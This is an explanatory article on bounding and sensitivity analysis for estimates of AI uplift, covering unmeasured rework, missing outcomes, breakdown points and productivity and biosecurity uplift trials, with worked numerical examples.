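# Bounds and sensitivity analysis for AI uplift estimates with unobserved quantities

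## What is an AI uplift estimate, and what does it leave unobserved?

AI uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to an outcome, such as the time a task takes, the chance of success or the value of what someone produces, compared with the same work without that access. Employers and economists estimate it to learn how AI affects productivity, while AI developers and governments estimate it to learn whether a chatbot would help an amateur build a weapon. In both settings, the estimate often depends on a quantity that nobody measured. Bounds give the range of uplift values consistent with the data, and a sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption about the unmeasured quantity can be before the conclusion changes.

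Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (late 2025) illustrates how such gaps arise. It used 100,000 real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. From each transcript, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude. The estimated time without AI averaged about 90 minutes, and the estimated reduction was about 80%. On those figures, a typical task takes about 18 minutes with Claude.

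Neither number was measured directly. A transcript ends when the user leaves the chat, so it doesn't include any time they then spent checking or revising the answer, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledged. If that took half an hour, the saving on the 90-minute task would drop from 72 minutes to 42, or from 80% to 47%. The unaided time is even less certain, because nobody did these tasks without Claude. If a professional would have needed only an hour, the saving would be 70% before any checking.

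Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, nearly as high as the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But a rank correlation only measures whether longer tasks got longer estimates. Doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged while increasing the implied time saving.

Anthropic extrapolated the result to an extra 1.8% a year of US labour productivity growth over a decade, which would roughly double the recent rate. In January 2026 the company accounted for tasks at which Claude fails, and this halved the productivity estimate, according to the news site The Decoder.

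### What the word covers

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an increase. That objection is fair, since AI can slow people down and the measure has to allow for zero and negative values.

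Measuring productivity by time alone rewards carelessness. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which two analysts use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other sends the draft off unchecked after six minutes, which saves 28 minutes more but leaves two wrong figures for somebody else to find. Lijo therefore pairs two measures. The first is time saved, defined as one minus the ratio of average time with AI to average time without it. The second is the change in the share of finished work that contains an escaped defect, meaning an error still present at handover. An independent auditor would look for those errors in the work of both groups, without knowing who had AI.

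METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, defines value uplift as the factor by which AI raises the value of someone's work when they are free to change which tasks they do. This is a broader outcome than the time saved on a fixed list of tasks, which misses the benefit people get from shifting their work towards the tasks that AI speeds up.

Dangerous-capability studies instead estimate how much more likely a novice is to succeed with AI at a task such as a step in making a virus. OpenAI's rules for its own models, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), list biological and chemical capabilities among the three areas the company tracks. These studies compare novices who have AI with novices who have the internet, since anyone can use search engines and online manuals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in a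 working laboratory in which one group had ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other had only the internet.

An uplift estimate depends heavily on which outcome the researchers measure. In a trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of the 77 people with access to large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) completed the core laboratory sequence, against 5 of the 76 with only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices solved biology problems at a computer, and those with LLMs did far better. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet-only group. Both results can be right because the first study measured laboratory work and the second measured problem-solving at a computer.

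Statisticians call the exact quantity a study aims to measure its estimand. A full definition specifies the people, the tasks, the AI system, the comparison condition, the outcome and the kind of average. It also specifies whether the study measures the effect of offering people AI, which some won't use, or the effect of using it.

The choice of average can reverse the finding. Suppose AI increases the time for an email from 10 minutes to 15 and cuts the time for a report from 100 minutes to 80. The average change per task is a 15% increase, but the total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a saving of 14%. Lijo recommends the ratio of totals because it answers the question managers ask. Many studies instead run a regression on the logarithm of time, which compares geometric means. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used this method to estimate that people reproducing published research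 by hand took 2.11 times as long as people working with an AI agent.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

For one worker doing one task, Y(1) is the outcome with AI and Y(0) is the outcome without it. If the outcome is time in minutes, AI saves Y(0) − Y(1) minutes. If the outcome is success, uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). Y(1) and Y(0) are called potential outcomes, and the one that did not happen is the counterfactual.

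Only one of the two potential outcomes can be observed for any brief. If an analyst writes it with AI, we observe Y(1), the outcome with AI, but not Y(0), the outcome without it. Having the analyst write the brief again without AI would not reveal Y(0), because they would already know the figures. *Causal Inference* (2017) traces this notation to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, and the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" to Paul Holland. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe it as a missing data problem that no survey or sensor can fix, since the missing outcome never occurred.

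Randomly assigning which tasks get AI makes it possible to estimate the average uplift, though the uplift on any single task remains unobserved. The assignment doesn't depend on how long a task would take with or without AI, so the tasks in each group are a fair sample of all the tasks in the study. The average time of the tasks done with AI therefore estimates the average Y(1) for the whole study, and the average time of the unaided tasks estimates the average Y(0). The difference between these averages estimates the average uplift.

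An average uplift estimate is valuable, but it leaves open questions such as whether AI helps on every task. Suppose that in a very large trial, half the AI tasks take 40 minutes and half take 100, while half the unaided tasks take 60 minutes and half take 120. AI saves 20 minutes on average. It might take 20 minutes off every task. Or it might cut the 120-minute tasks to 40 minutes and lengthen the 60-minute tasks to 100, helping on half the tasks and hurting on the rest. Both possibilities produce the same times in each group, so the trial's results can't show which is true.

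All this describes an ideal trial, in which everyone sticks to the assigned condition and nobody drops out. Dominitz and Manski point out that such trials are rare. In AI studies, participants can also easily break the rules, since someone in the unaided group can open a chatbot in another tab.

### The quantities that go unobserved

Six gaps recur in uplift estimates:

- Rework is the time people spend correcting or redoing output after its first handover, and *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that productivity figures without it can systematically overstate what organisations gain.
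- Unaided performance is often a guess, and people guess badly: participants in an early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, as METR (2026) recalled when reporting a later survey.
- People and tasks go missing, sometimes because of AI itself: 30% to 50% of the developers whom METR (2026) surveyed about a later trial were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without it.
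- The task mix changes, because people with AI take on jobs they would never have attempted before, and a long list of cheap new jobs can look like more value than it is.
- Model capability can go unused: in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, LLMs working alone often beat the novices who had LLMs to help them, so a more practised user might have got more out of the same models.
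- Confounding arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, since the keenest adopters may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

These gaps bias estimates in different directions. Unrecorded rework usually makes AI look more helpful than it is, while withheld tasks probably make it look less helpful, since METR's developers held back work on which they expected AI to help a lot. An analyst with both problems cannot assume that the two biases cancel out.

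### A 100-minute task

In a hypothetical example, a task takes an average of 100 minutes without AI. With AI, it takes an average of 70 minutes up to handover, including writing the prompts, reading the output and any checking the worker chooses to do. A well-run randomized trial measures both averages, so the 30-minute saving at handover is reliable.

After handover, some of the work comes back. Unaided work comes back too, so what matters is the extra share that comes back because of AI. Call that share r. If 5% of unaided outputs and 15% of AI-assisted outputs need redoing, r is 0.10. The example assumes that AI does not make returns rarer, which keeps r between 0 and 1. Call the cost of each extra return w, in minutes, no matter who does the repair. Averaged over all tasks, the extra rework costs r × w minutes per task, and so

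net saving = 30 − r × w.

The trial stopped its clocks at handover. It recorded neither r nor w.

### Why more data may not help

The net saving is subject to two kinds of uncertainty, which change differently as a study grows. Sampling uncertainty comes from observing only some of the tasks. If task times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and the trial has 100 tasks in each group, a 95% confidence interval around the 30-minute difference runs from about 19 to 41 minutes. With 10,000 tasks in each group, it runs from about 29 to 31 minutes.

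Identification uncertainty comes from what the study does not record, so collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If the clock stops at handover, timing ten thousand more tasks the same way reveals nothing further about r or w. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who formalised it in 1949 with a thought experiment. Suppose a researcher already knew the full probability distribution of everything the study observes, as if from unlimited data. Anything the researcher still could not work out is an identification problem. Manski's remedy is better data, or assumptions that people have good reason to believe.

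A 95% confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times on fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the value that the estimate would approach with unlimited data. In the example, that value is the saving at handover. The net saving does not enter the calculation, so the interval is not guaranteed to contain it.

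A larger study can be more misleading. Suppose the true net saving is 20 minutes. The small trial's interval, 19 to 41 minutes, happens to include that value, but the large trial's interval, 29 to 31 minutes, excludes it. Anthropic's sample of 100,000 conversations has a similar problem. Its sampling error is tiny, but even a million conversations would not show what happened after users closed the chat.

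Sampling uncertainty can be the larger problem. In the laboratory trial where 4 novices with LLMs and 5 without finished the core sequence, those with LLMs were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with both a large drop in success and a more than twofold rise. More participants would narrow the interval considerably, but would not show how people with better prompting skills would have done.

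### Point and partial identification

A quantity is point-identified when unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. In the 100-minute example, the saving at handover is point-identified if the trial is sound, but the net saving also requires a further assumption, such as r × w = 0. Anyone who reports 30 minutes as the time AI saves has made that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

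A quantity is partially identified when unlimited data and the stated assumptions would still leave a range of possible values, but a narrower range than is logically possible. The values that remain make up the identified set. By Manski's account, econometricians for most of the twentieth century thought that data and assumptions gave either a single number or nothing usable, so they made whatever assumptions they needed to get a single number.

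In the example, the identified set for the net saving contains every value of 30 − r × w that an admissible pair of r and w can produce. If nobody knows anything about rework, many pairs are admissible and the set is wide. An audit of returned work or a defensible limit on how long a repair can take would rule out some pairs. A stronger assumption would shrink the set further, but fewer people would believe the result. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

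## How can a range be calculated when a quantity is missing?

The basic method is to calculate the result twice, once with the lowest value the missing quantity could take and once with the highest. The economist Charles Manski set it out in 1989 for a study of homeless people. Researchers interview a sample, return six months later to see who has found a home, and can locate only some of the people they interviewed. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) uses this example to prove that the resulting range is the narrowest the data allow. The same arithmetic works for an AI study with missing results.

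### The worst case and the best case

Take an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a novice completes a laboratory task (1) or doesn't (0). The average of this outcome is the success rate. If researchers learn the outcome for a share p of the participants, then

average = p × (average among observed people) + (1 − p) × (average among missing people).

The study provides everything on the right except the average among missing people, which must lie between 0, if they all failed, and 1, if they all succeeded. Putting in 0 gives the lower bound, which is p times the observed average. Putting in 1 gives the upper bound, which is higher by 1 − p, so the range is as wide as the share of people who are missing.

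Suppose 80% of participants report a result and 60% of those succeeded. The success rate for all participants lies between 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, if everyone who didn't report failed, and 48% + 20% = 68%, if they all succeeded. Reporting 60% for all participants assumes that the missing ones succeeded at the same rate as the others. Molinari classes this assumption as non-refutable because the observed data could not contradict it.

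Uplift is a difference between two averages, and both can have gaps. Horowitz and Manski (2000), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments With Missing Covariate and Outcome Data*, derived bounds for trials with this problem. The lowest possible uplift combines the lowest success rate with AI and the highest without it, and the highest possible uplift does the reverse. Say 90% of the AI group report a result and 60% of those succeeded, which puts that group's rate between 54% and 64%. In the other group 80% report and 50% of those succeeded, so its rate is between 40% and 60%. Uplift then lies between 54 − 60 = −6 percentage points and 64 − 40 = +24. The width, 30 points, is the sum of the two missing shares. (Trimming bounds, which add an assumption about who drops out, can be narrower.)

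The gap is much larger when people choose whether to use AI, a case Manski worked out in 1990. Each person's outcome under the other choice is missing, and randomization has not made users and non-users comparable. Suppose half of a company's staff use a chatbot, and 70% of users and 50% of non-users finish a project on time. If everyone used the chatbot, the on-time rate would be between 35%, if all current non-users finished late, and 85%, if they all finished on time. If nobody used it, the same reasoning gives a rate between 25% and 75%. The chatbot's effect is therefore between −40 and +60 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide, because one average is missing the non-users' outcomes, the other is missing the users', and the two groups together make up the whole staff. The range also always includes zero, so the data alone cannot show whether AI helps.

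A worst-case range can still rule out some claims. In *Partial Identification*, Mendez (2026) simulated 1,000 workers, some of whom took a training course. Trained workers found jobs 38 percentage points more often, but the true effect was only 27 points, because experienced people were more likely both to take the course and to get hired. The worst-case range, from −30 to +70 points, included the true effect and excluded a 75-point benefit. It stayed 100 points wide as the sample grew from 100 workers to 5,000.

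Task times are harder to bound because they have no natural maximum, and the width of the range is the missing share multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest possible outcomes. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, point out that a single missing value can make the bounds on an average infinite. Researchers can avoid this by setting a time limit or by reporting the median. If they have times for 80 of 100 tasks, the median is lowest when the 20 missing tasks were the quickest, because the 50th task overall is then the 30th of the recorded ones. The median is highest when the missing tasks were the slowest, because the 50th task overall is then also the 50th of the recorded ones. So the median for all tasks lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the recorded times, however long the missing tasks took.

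### Bounds for the 100-minute task

The net saving on the hypothetical 100-minute task is 30 − r × w minutes, where r is the extra share of work that comes back because of AI and w is the minutes each extra return takes. If each return means doing the whole task again by hand, w is 100 and the net saving is 30 − 100r minutes. The range of the net saving then depends on what the analyst assumes about r.

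| Assumption | Possible values of r | Net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | −70 to +130 |
| AI never reduces rework | 0 to 1 | −70 to +30 |
| AI never reduces rework, and raises the return rate by at most 40 points | 0 to 0.4 | −10 to +30 |

The saving, as defined, can reach 130 minutes on a 100-minute task because it includes the extra time spent when an output comes back. If every unaided output comes back and no AI-assisted output does, the unaided work takes 200 minutes in total and the AI-assisted work takes 70. At the other extreme, only the AI-assisted outputs come back, so the AI-assisted work takes 170 minutes and the unaided work takes 100.

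The figure of 100 minutes for w also needs evidence. Timing a sample of repairs would provide it, and might well show that most repairs take less time than a full redo. If repairs averaged 50 minutes, the range in the last row of the table would be +10 to +30, and AI would save time throughout that range.

An analyst would want return records for work done with and without AI to justify the assumption that AI never reduces rework. That assumption could easily be false where people use AI to catch errors in their drafts before handing them over. A blind audit of escaped defects would also help, though it measures something slightly different, because unnoticed defects cause no rework.

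The cap of 0.4 is easier to defend. If a ticketing system shows that no more than 40% of AI-assisted outputs come back, r cannot exceed 0.4, whatever happens to the unaided work. Where no such system exists, researchers can follow up a random sample of finished tasks. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock et al., 2017) combines this kind of second sample with worst-case bounds. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen AI-assisted tasks came back, the 95% confidence interval for the return rate would run from about 21% to 39%, with the upper end just under the cap.

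Even with the cap, the range includes a loss of 10 minutes. The saving reaches zero at r = 0.3, the breakdown point, so concluding that AI saves time requires evidence that r is below 0.3.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Researchers who cannot measure the missing quantity often restrict it with an assumption about how people behave. The example of the company whose staff chose whether to use a chatbot, where the range was −40 to +60 points, shows how much the common assumptions narrow a range.

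*Monotone response* is the assumption that AI never makes anyone's outcome worse. It raises the lower bound to zero and leaves the upper bound at +60. It is a poor assumption for most uplift studies, because they are usually run to find out whether AI helps.

*Monotone selection* is the assumption that the people who chose AI would do at least as well on average as the others, both with and without AI. The current non-users would then be on time at most 70% of the time with AI, and the current users at least 50% of the time without it. This lowers the upper bound from +60 to +20 percentage points, the observed difference between the two groups, and leaves the lower bound at −40. Performance records from before the chatbot arrived could support the half of the assumption about work without AI, by showing that the eventual users were already doing better, but they could not show who would do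 better with AI. The assumption is wrong if struggling staff are the most eager for help.

*Bounded differences* allow the two groups to differ by a limited amount. If their on-time rates under the same condition would differ by at most 10 points, the effect lies between +10 and +30. A limit of zero gives exactly +20, and a loose enough limit gives the worst-case range again. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses a single number in this way to move continuously from an exact assumption to Manski's no-assumption bounds.

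An *instrument* is something that changes whether people use AI without affecting their results in any other way. A lottery for chatbot licences could be one. Suppose 90% of the winners use AI and 70% of those finish on time, while 90% of the losers don't use it and 50% of those finish on time. The winners' results put the on-time rate if everyone used AI between 63% and 73%, since the outcome with AI is missing for only a tenth of them. The losers' results put the rate if nobody used AI between 45% and 55%, so the effect of AI is between +8 and +28 percentage points. Each group also gives a much wider range for the other rate. Because the lottery made the groups alike, each true rate must lie where its two ranges overlap.

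If the ranges don't overlap, something is wrong with the instrument. For example, the winners may also have got a training course. Cooper and colleagues reanalysed a study of bombing in the Vietnam War and found that the data were incompatible with the assumption that the instrument affected the outcome only through the bombing. Where exact equality between groups is implausible, *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) replaces it with an inequality. An employer might accept, for example, that experienced staff would finish on time at least as often as new staff, with or without AI.

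Dominitz and Manski recommend showing explicitly how stronger assumptions narrow the range but reduce credibility. Researchers can start with weak assumptions and add to them, or start with strong ones and relax them, until they reach a balance they can accept. Manski argues that scientists and the public both reward strong conclusions, which pushes researchers towards assumptions they can't defend. He calls this the lure of incredible certitude. A very narrow range can be a warning sign that an assumption is false. Molinari describes work by Maria Ponomareva and Elie Tamer showing that a false assumption can make the range misleadingly narrow, because few values fit both the data and the assumption.

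### Sharp bounds and linked inputs

Bounds are sharp when the same data and assumptions cannot justify a narrower range. Wider bounds can still contain the true value, but they waste information. Bounds are often too wide when an analyst calculates several ranges separately and then combines their endpoints.

Suppose a newer AI tool gets the 100-minute task to handover in 50 minutes, compared with 70 for the old one, and the extra rework is the same for both. With r between 0 and 0.4 and w at 100, the old tool saves between −10 and +30 minutes and the new one between +10 and +50. Although these ranges overlap heavily, the new tool saves exactly 20 minutes more, because the unknown rework is the same in both calculations and cancels out. Subtracting opposite ends of the ranges would wrongly allow anything from 20 minutes worse to 60 minutes better, because it treats the rework as if it could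 differ between the tools.

Limits on combinations of inputs can also narrow the range. If timesheets show that extra rework averages at most 20 minutes per task, r = 0.4 and w = 100 cannot both be true, since together they imply 40 minutes. The lower bound on the old tool's saving then rises from −10 to +10, a change that someone who varied r and w independently would miss.

Molinari gives a subtler example, which translates easily into task times. Researchers have times for two-thirds of the tasks, and those times are spread evenly between 0 and 3 hours. The share of all tasks finished within one hour could be anything from 2/9 to 5/9, and the share finished within two hours anything from 4/9 to 7/9. Each range is sharp. But the two shares cannot be 5/9 and 6/9 at once, although each figure is inside its range, because only 1/9 of the tasks would then take between one and two hours, and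 the recorded tasks alone account for 2/9.

### Software that calculates sharp bounds

Sharp bounds are hard to find by hand when a study has several gaps. In 2024, Duarte and colleagues introduced autobounds, a program that calculates them for outcomes and conditions that fall into categories. The user supplies the estimand, a diagram of which variables can affect which others, any further assumptions and the data.

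The program lists every way a person could respond. If the outcome is success or failure, there are four types of people: those who succeed either way, those who succeed only with AI, those who succeed only without it, and those who always fail. Average uplift is the share who succeed only with AI minus the share who succeed only without it. The program searches the mixes of types that reproduce the observed data for those that give the lowest and highest average uplift. A licence lottery adds four ways of responding to the licence, from always using AI to never using it, which makes 16 combinations.

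Cooper and colleagues calculate such a range on simulated data about college education and voting, where the true effect was 13 percentage points. Unmeasured differences between people pushed a standard adjusted estimate up to 72 points. The worst-case range was −16 to +84. They then assumed that, at either level of education, people from richer families would vote at least as often on average as people from poorer ones. That raised the lower bound to +10, so the effect had to be positive. They stress that such an assumption should come from knowledge of the subject and ideally be stated before the analysis.

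The search can be slow because the computation that such programs require can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories (*Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, 2026). If a user stops the search early, the bounds that autobounds has certified by then are still valid, but they may be wider than necessary (*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, 2026). Some problems don't need a long search. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) provides a test that identifies in advance when the answer is a single value or can be found with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The paper's software and autobounds returned the same intervals on the examples compared.

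Autobounds needs an approximation for continuous outcomes such as task times. Cooper and colleagues sort the outcome into bins, five by default, and calculate bounds from the ends of each bin. They give no general limit on the error this introduces, so an analyst should check whether the result changes with the number of bins.

### Confidence intervals for a range

The bounds so far treat the observed averages as exact. In a real study, these averages come from a sample, so the ends of the range are uncertain. A confidence interval that accounts for this can be designed to contain either the whole identified set or only the true value inside it.

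In the 100-minute trial with 100 tasks per group, the standard error of the saving at handover is about 5.7 minutes. If r is between 0 and 0.4, the estimated range for the net saving is −10 to +30 minutes, and each end has the same standard error. To contain the whole true range in 95% of repeated studies, the interval must extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from about −21 to +41 minutes.

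Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that a shorter interval is enough to cover the true value. Suppose the true saving is 30 minutes, at the top of the set. The interval can miss it if sampling error makes the estimated upper end too low. For the interval's lower end to rise above 30 minutes, the sampling error would have to be nearly 50 minutes, which practically never happens. The full 5% risk of missing the true value can therefore be allowed on one side, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645. The resulting interval runs from about −19 to +39. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but the whole set only 90% of the time.

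This reasoning fails when the set is very narrow, because errors in both directions then matter. If the set contains only one value, a multiplier of 1.645 gives only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski therefore raise the multiplier towards 1.96 as the set narrows. Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, examined when that correction works and proposed an alternative that first checks whether the two ends are close together and uses the larger multiplier if they are.

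Most later research has aimed to cover the true value. But Molinari notes Marc Henry and Alexei Onatski's argument that a policymaker who wants a decision to hold up across every possibility may prefer to cover the whole set. The choice matters less as the study grows. With 10,000 tasks per group, both intervals run from roughly −11 to +31 minutes, and nearly all of their width comes from the unmeasured rework. Reporting the estimated bounds alongside the confidence interval shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes.

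Small studies need more care, especially when software finds each bound by searching for a minimum or maximum. In that case the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the data, can produce intervals that are too narrow. Cooper and colleagues use smaller subsamples instead. In simulations, their method cut the part of the width due to sampling error to between a seventh and a quarter of what the original autobounds procedure gave. They caution that it may perform poorly with 100 observations or fewer, and many AI trials are about that size.

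### How a range differs from a Bayesian posterior

A range for the net saving does not show which values inside it are more likely, so the midpoint of −10 to +30 is not a best guess, and the ends are not necessarily unlikely. A Bayesian analysis does assign probabilities. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about r before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior.

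Data on handover times cannot update beliefs about rework unless the prior links the two, so analysts with different priors can still disagree however many tasks are timed. Suppose the trial is so large that the 30-minute saving at handover is certain, and three analysts agree that r is between 0 and 0.4. The first thinks all values in that range are equally likely, so she expects a net saving of 10 minutes and gives a 75% chance that AI saves time. The second thinks low values are more likely, with the probability density falling linearly to zero at 0.4. He expects a saving of about 17 minutes and gives a 94% chance that AI saves time. The third has the reverse prior, with the density rising linearly from zero at r = 0. She expects a saving of about 3 minutes and gives a 56% chance that AI saves time.

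For a point-identified quantity, a large enough sample usually leads such analysts to similar estimates. When the data only bound the quantity, the posterior can also look more precise than the data justify. The analyst who assigned equal probabilities would report a 95% credible interval of −9 to +29 minutes, which is narrower than the identified set and so leaves out values the data cannot exclude. According to Molinari, Hyungsik Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed that this problem is general in large samples. She also describes a compromise by Toru Kitagawa and Raffaella Giacomini, who use one prior for the quantities the data can inform and every admissible prior for the rest. In the example, their method would give average savings of anywhere from −10 to +30 minutes, the same range as the bounds.

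A prior is more useful when it rests on evidence. If ten similar teams had recorded their rework, an analyst could use those records to estimate which values of r are likely, and a manager would learn more from that than from the range alone. The conclusion would then depend on how closely the new team resembled those ten, which the analyst couldn't judge from the handover times.

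## How far can an assumption fail before the conclusion changes?

Analysts who disagree about which values of r are likely can still agree on the net saving at each one. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst chooses a sensitivity parameter, which is either a measure of how badly an assumption fails or the value of an unobserved quantity, then recalculates and reports the result for every value the parameter could have.

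In the 100-minute task, the net saving is 30 − r × w minutes, where r is the extra share of work that comes back and w is the number of minutes each return takes. If w is 100, the saving is 30 minutes when r is 0, 20 when r is 0.1, 10 when r is 0.2 and −10 when r is 0.4.

The parameter can also be an upper limit, k, on r. If r lies between 0 and k, the net saving lies between 30 − 100k and 30 minutes, so a higher k gives a wider range.

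### The breakdown point and the frontier

Often the reader only wants to know whether the main finding still holds. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) therefore reverses the usual order by fixing the conclusion and then looking for the weakest assumptions that support it. The breakdown point is the smallest failure of an assumption at which the conclusion no longer follows.

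When AI saves 30 minutes per task before rework, the conclusion "AI saves time" holds as long as the extra rework averages less than 30 minutes per task. It fails when r × w reaches 30, where r is the extra share of outputs returned because of AI and w is the minutes of rework per return. The breakdown point is r = 0.30 if each return takes 100 minutes to rework, and r = 0.50 if each takes 60. If each takes less than 30 minutes, the conclusion holds even if AI causes every output to be returned.

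Plotting the breakdown point for every value of w gives the curve r = 30/w, which is the breakdown frontier. Any combination of r and w below the curve leaves a net saving, and Masten and Poirier call this area the robust region. Above the curve, AI causes a net loss of time if r and w are the actual values. If they are upper bounds, the actual values may be much lower, so the evidence is inconclusive.

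A stronger conclusion has a lower frontier. "AI saves at least 10 minutes" is false if the extra rework exceeds 20 minutes, so its breakdown point is 0.20 when a return takes 100 minutes and 0.33 when it takes 60. The claim that AI saves 40 minutes has no robust region because it is false even without rework.

### Allowing for sampling error

These figures treat the 30-minute saving at handover as exact. With 100 tasks in each group, the one-sided 95% lower limit for that saving is about 21 minutes. If we round that down to 20 for simplicity, the conclusion "AI saves time" fails when r × w reaches 20. With w at 100, the lower limit of the breakdown point is therefore 0.20.

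| Conclusion | Saving at handover (minutes) | Breakdown r if w = 60 | Breakdown r if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves time | 30 (estimate) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AI saves time | 20 (lower limit) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| AI saves at least 10 minutes | 30 (estimate) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| AI saves at least 10 minutes | 20 (lower limit) | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The lower limit is the cautious number to report because overestimating the breakdown point makes a fragile finding look safe, whereas underestimating it only makes the finding look weaker than it is. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, therefore use an interval that runs from the lower limit to the largest possible failure. Masten and Poirier suggest that an upper limit could also help when two sides dispute a conclusion and one wants to show at what point it is no longer supported.

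With 10,000 tasks in each group, the lower limit of the breakdown point rises to about 0.29, close to the estimate of 0.30.

Statistical inference is simpler for the breakdown point than for a range. The data determine a single value for the breakdown point, even though they don't determine one for the net saving, so an ordinary confidence limit is enough. A frontier usually needs more care because the limit has to hold along the whole curve at once. Masten and Poirier use a bootstrap method to construct such a limit. In the 100-minute task, the frontier depends on only one estimated number, the saving at handover, so the lower limit of 20 minutes on that saving gives a limit for the frontier, r = 20/w, that holds for every w at once.

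### From faulty records to missing answers

The idea grew out of research on errors in data. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that researchers can often bound a quantity even when some records are wrong and they don't know which. In an earlier version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), they assumed a known limit on the share of wrong records and defined an "identification breakdown" point, the largest share of wrong records possible before the bounds reach the edge of the logically possible range.

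Suppose a company's log records that reviewers accepted 70% of AI-assisted outputs unchanged. If up to 10% of the entries may be wrong, the true share is between 60% and 80%. If up to 30% may be wrong, the upper bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out, so the identification breakdown point is 30%. The conclusion that reviewers accepted most outputs unchanged fails at a lower error rate, 20%, because the lower bound is then 50%.

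Statisticians already used "breakdown point" for the amount of bad data that could push an estimator to an absurd value. They calculated it before seeing any data, to guard against the worst case. Horowitz and Manski took the observed data as given and asked what could still be true, so their version suits an analyst with a finished study.

Kline and Santos studied missing records instead of wrong ones and defined the breakdown point for a specific conclusion. They used a number k to limit the largest gap, in any group, between the cumulative distributions of the missing and the observed outcomes. It runs from 0, the common assumption that people who didn't answer resemble similar people who did, to 1, the worst case. They interpret k as a limit on the share of missing people who don't resemble those who answered.

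In a trial where 80% of participants reported a result and 60% of those succeeded, this reading means that at most 0.2k of all participants are both missing and unlike the rest. The overall success rate is then between 60 − 12k percent, if they all failed, and 60 + 8k percent, if they all succeeded. At k = 1 this gives the worst-case range of 48% to 68%. The conclusion that more than half of the participants succeeded holds as long as k is below about 0.83, meaning that fewer than five-sixths of the missing participants are unlike the others.

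Kline and Santos used the method to check findings about American wages. In census data on men in their forties, weekly earnings were missing for 19% of the sample in 1980, 23% in 1990 and 28% in 2000. An extra year of schooling was associated with a larger increase in earnings in 1990 than in 1980, and this finding held until k reached 0.175, after allowing for sampling error. It was less robust for the lowest earners. The apparent changes between 1990 and 2000 were much less robust, because the data were consistent with no change when k was only 0.05.

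### Is a failure that large plausible?

A breakdown point of 0.175 or 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing how large such failures tend to be. It is also not a probability, so analysts with different priors on r can agree that the breakdown point is 0.30 but disagree about the chance that AI saves time. Kline and Santos compare the breakdown point to a p-value, to which readers can apply their own standard. Readers need some basis for that standard, and the best is usually an outside measurement of the same kind of failure.

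Kline and Santos compared missing and observed earnings using a 1973 survey that the government had linked to tax records. The records covered about 15,000 men and showed their earnings even if they hadn't reported them in the survey. Men with very low or very high earnings were the least likely to have answered. In the model that Kline and Santos relied on, the largest gap between the missing and the observed earnings, measured on the same scale as k, was 0.09 among men in their forties and 0.17 across all groups. A more flexible model gave 0.39 and 0.67, though they suspected it was fitting noise.

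The finding about 1980 and 1990 therefore looks fairly robust judged by the first pair of figures, but not by the second. The comparison also spans different years and surveys. Only 7% of the earnings were missing in the 1973 sample, compared with about a fifth in the later censuses, and people who don't report their earnings when most others do may be unusual.

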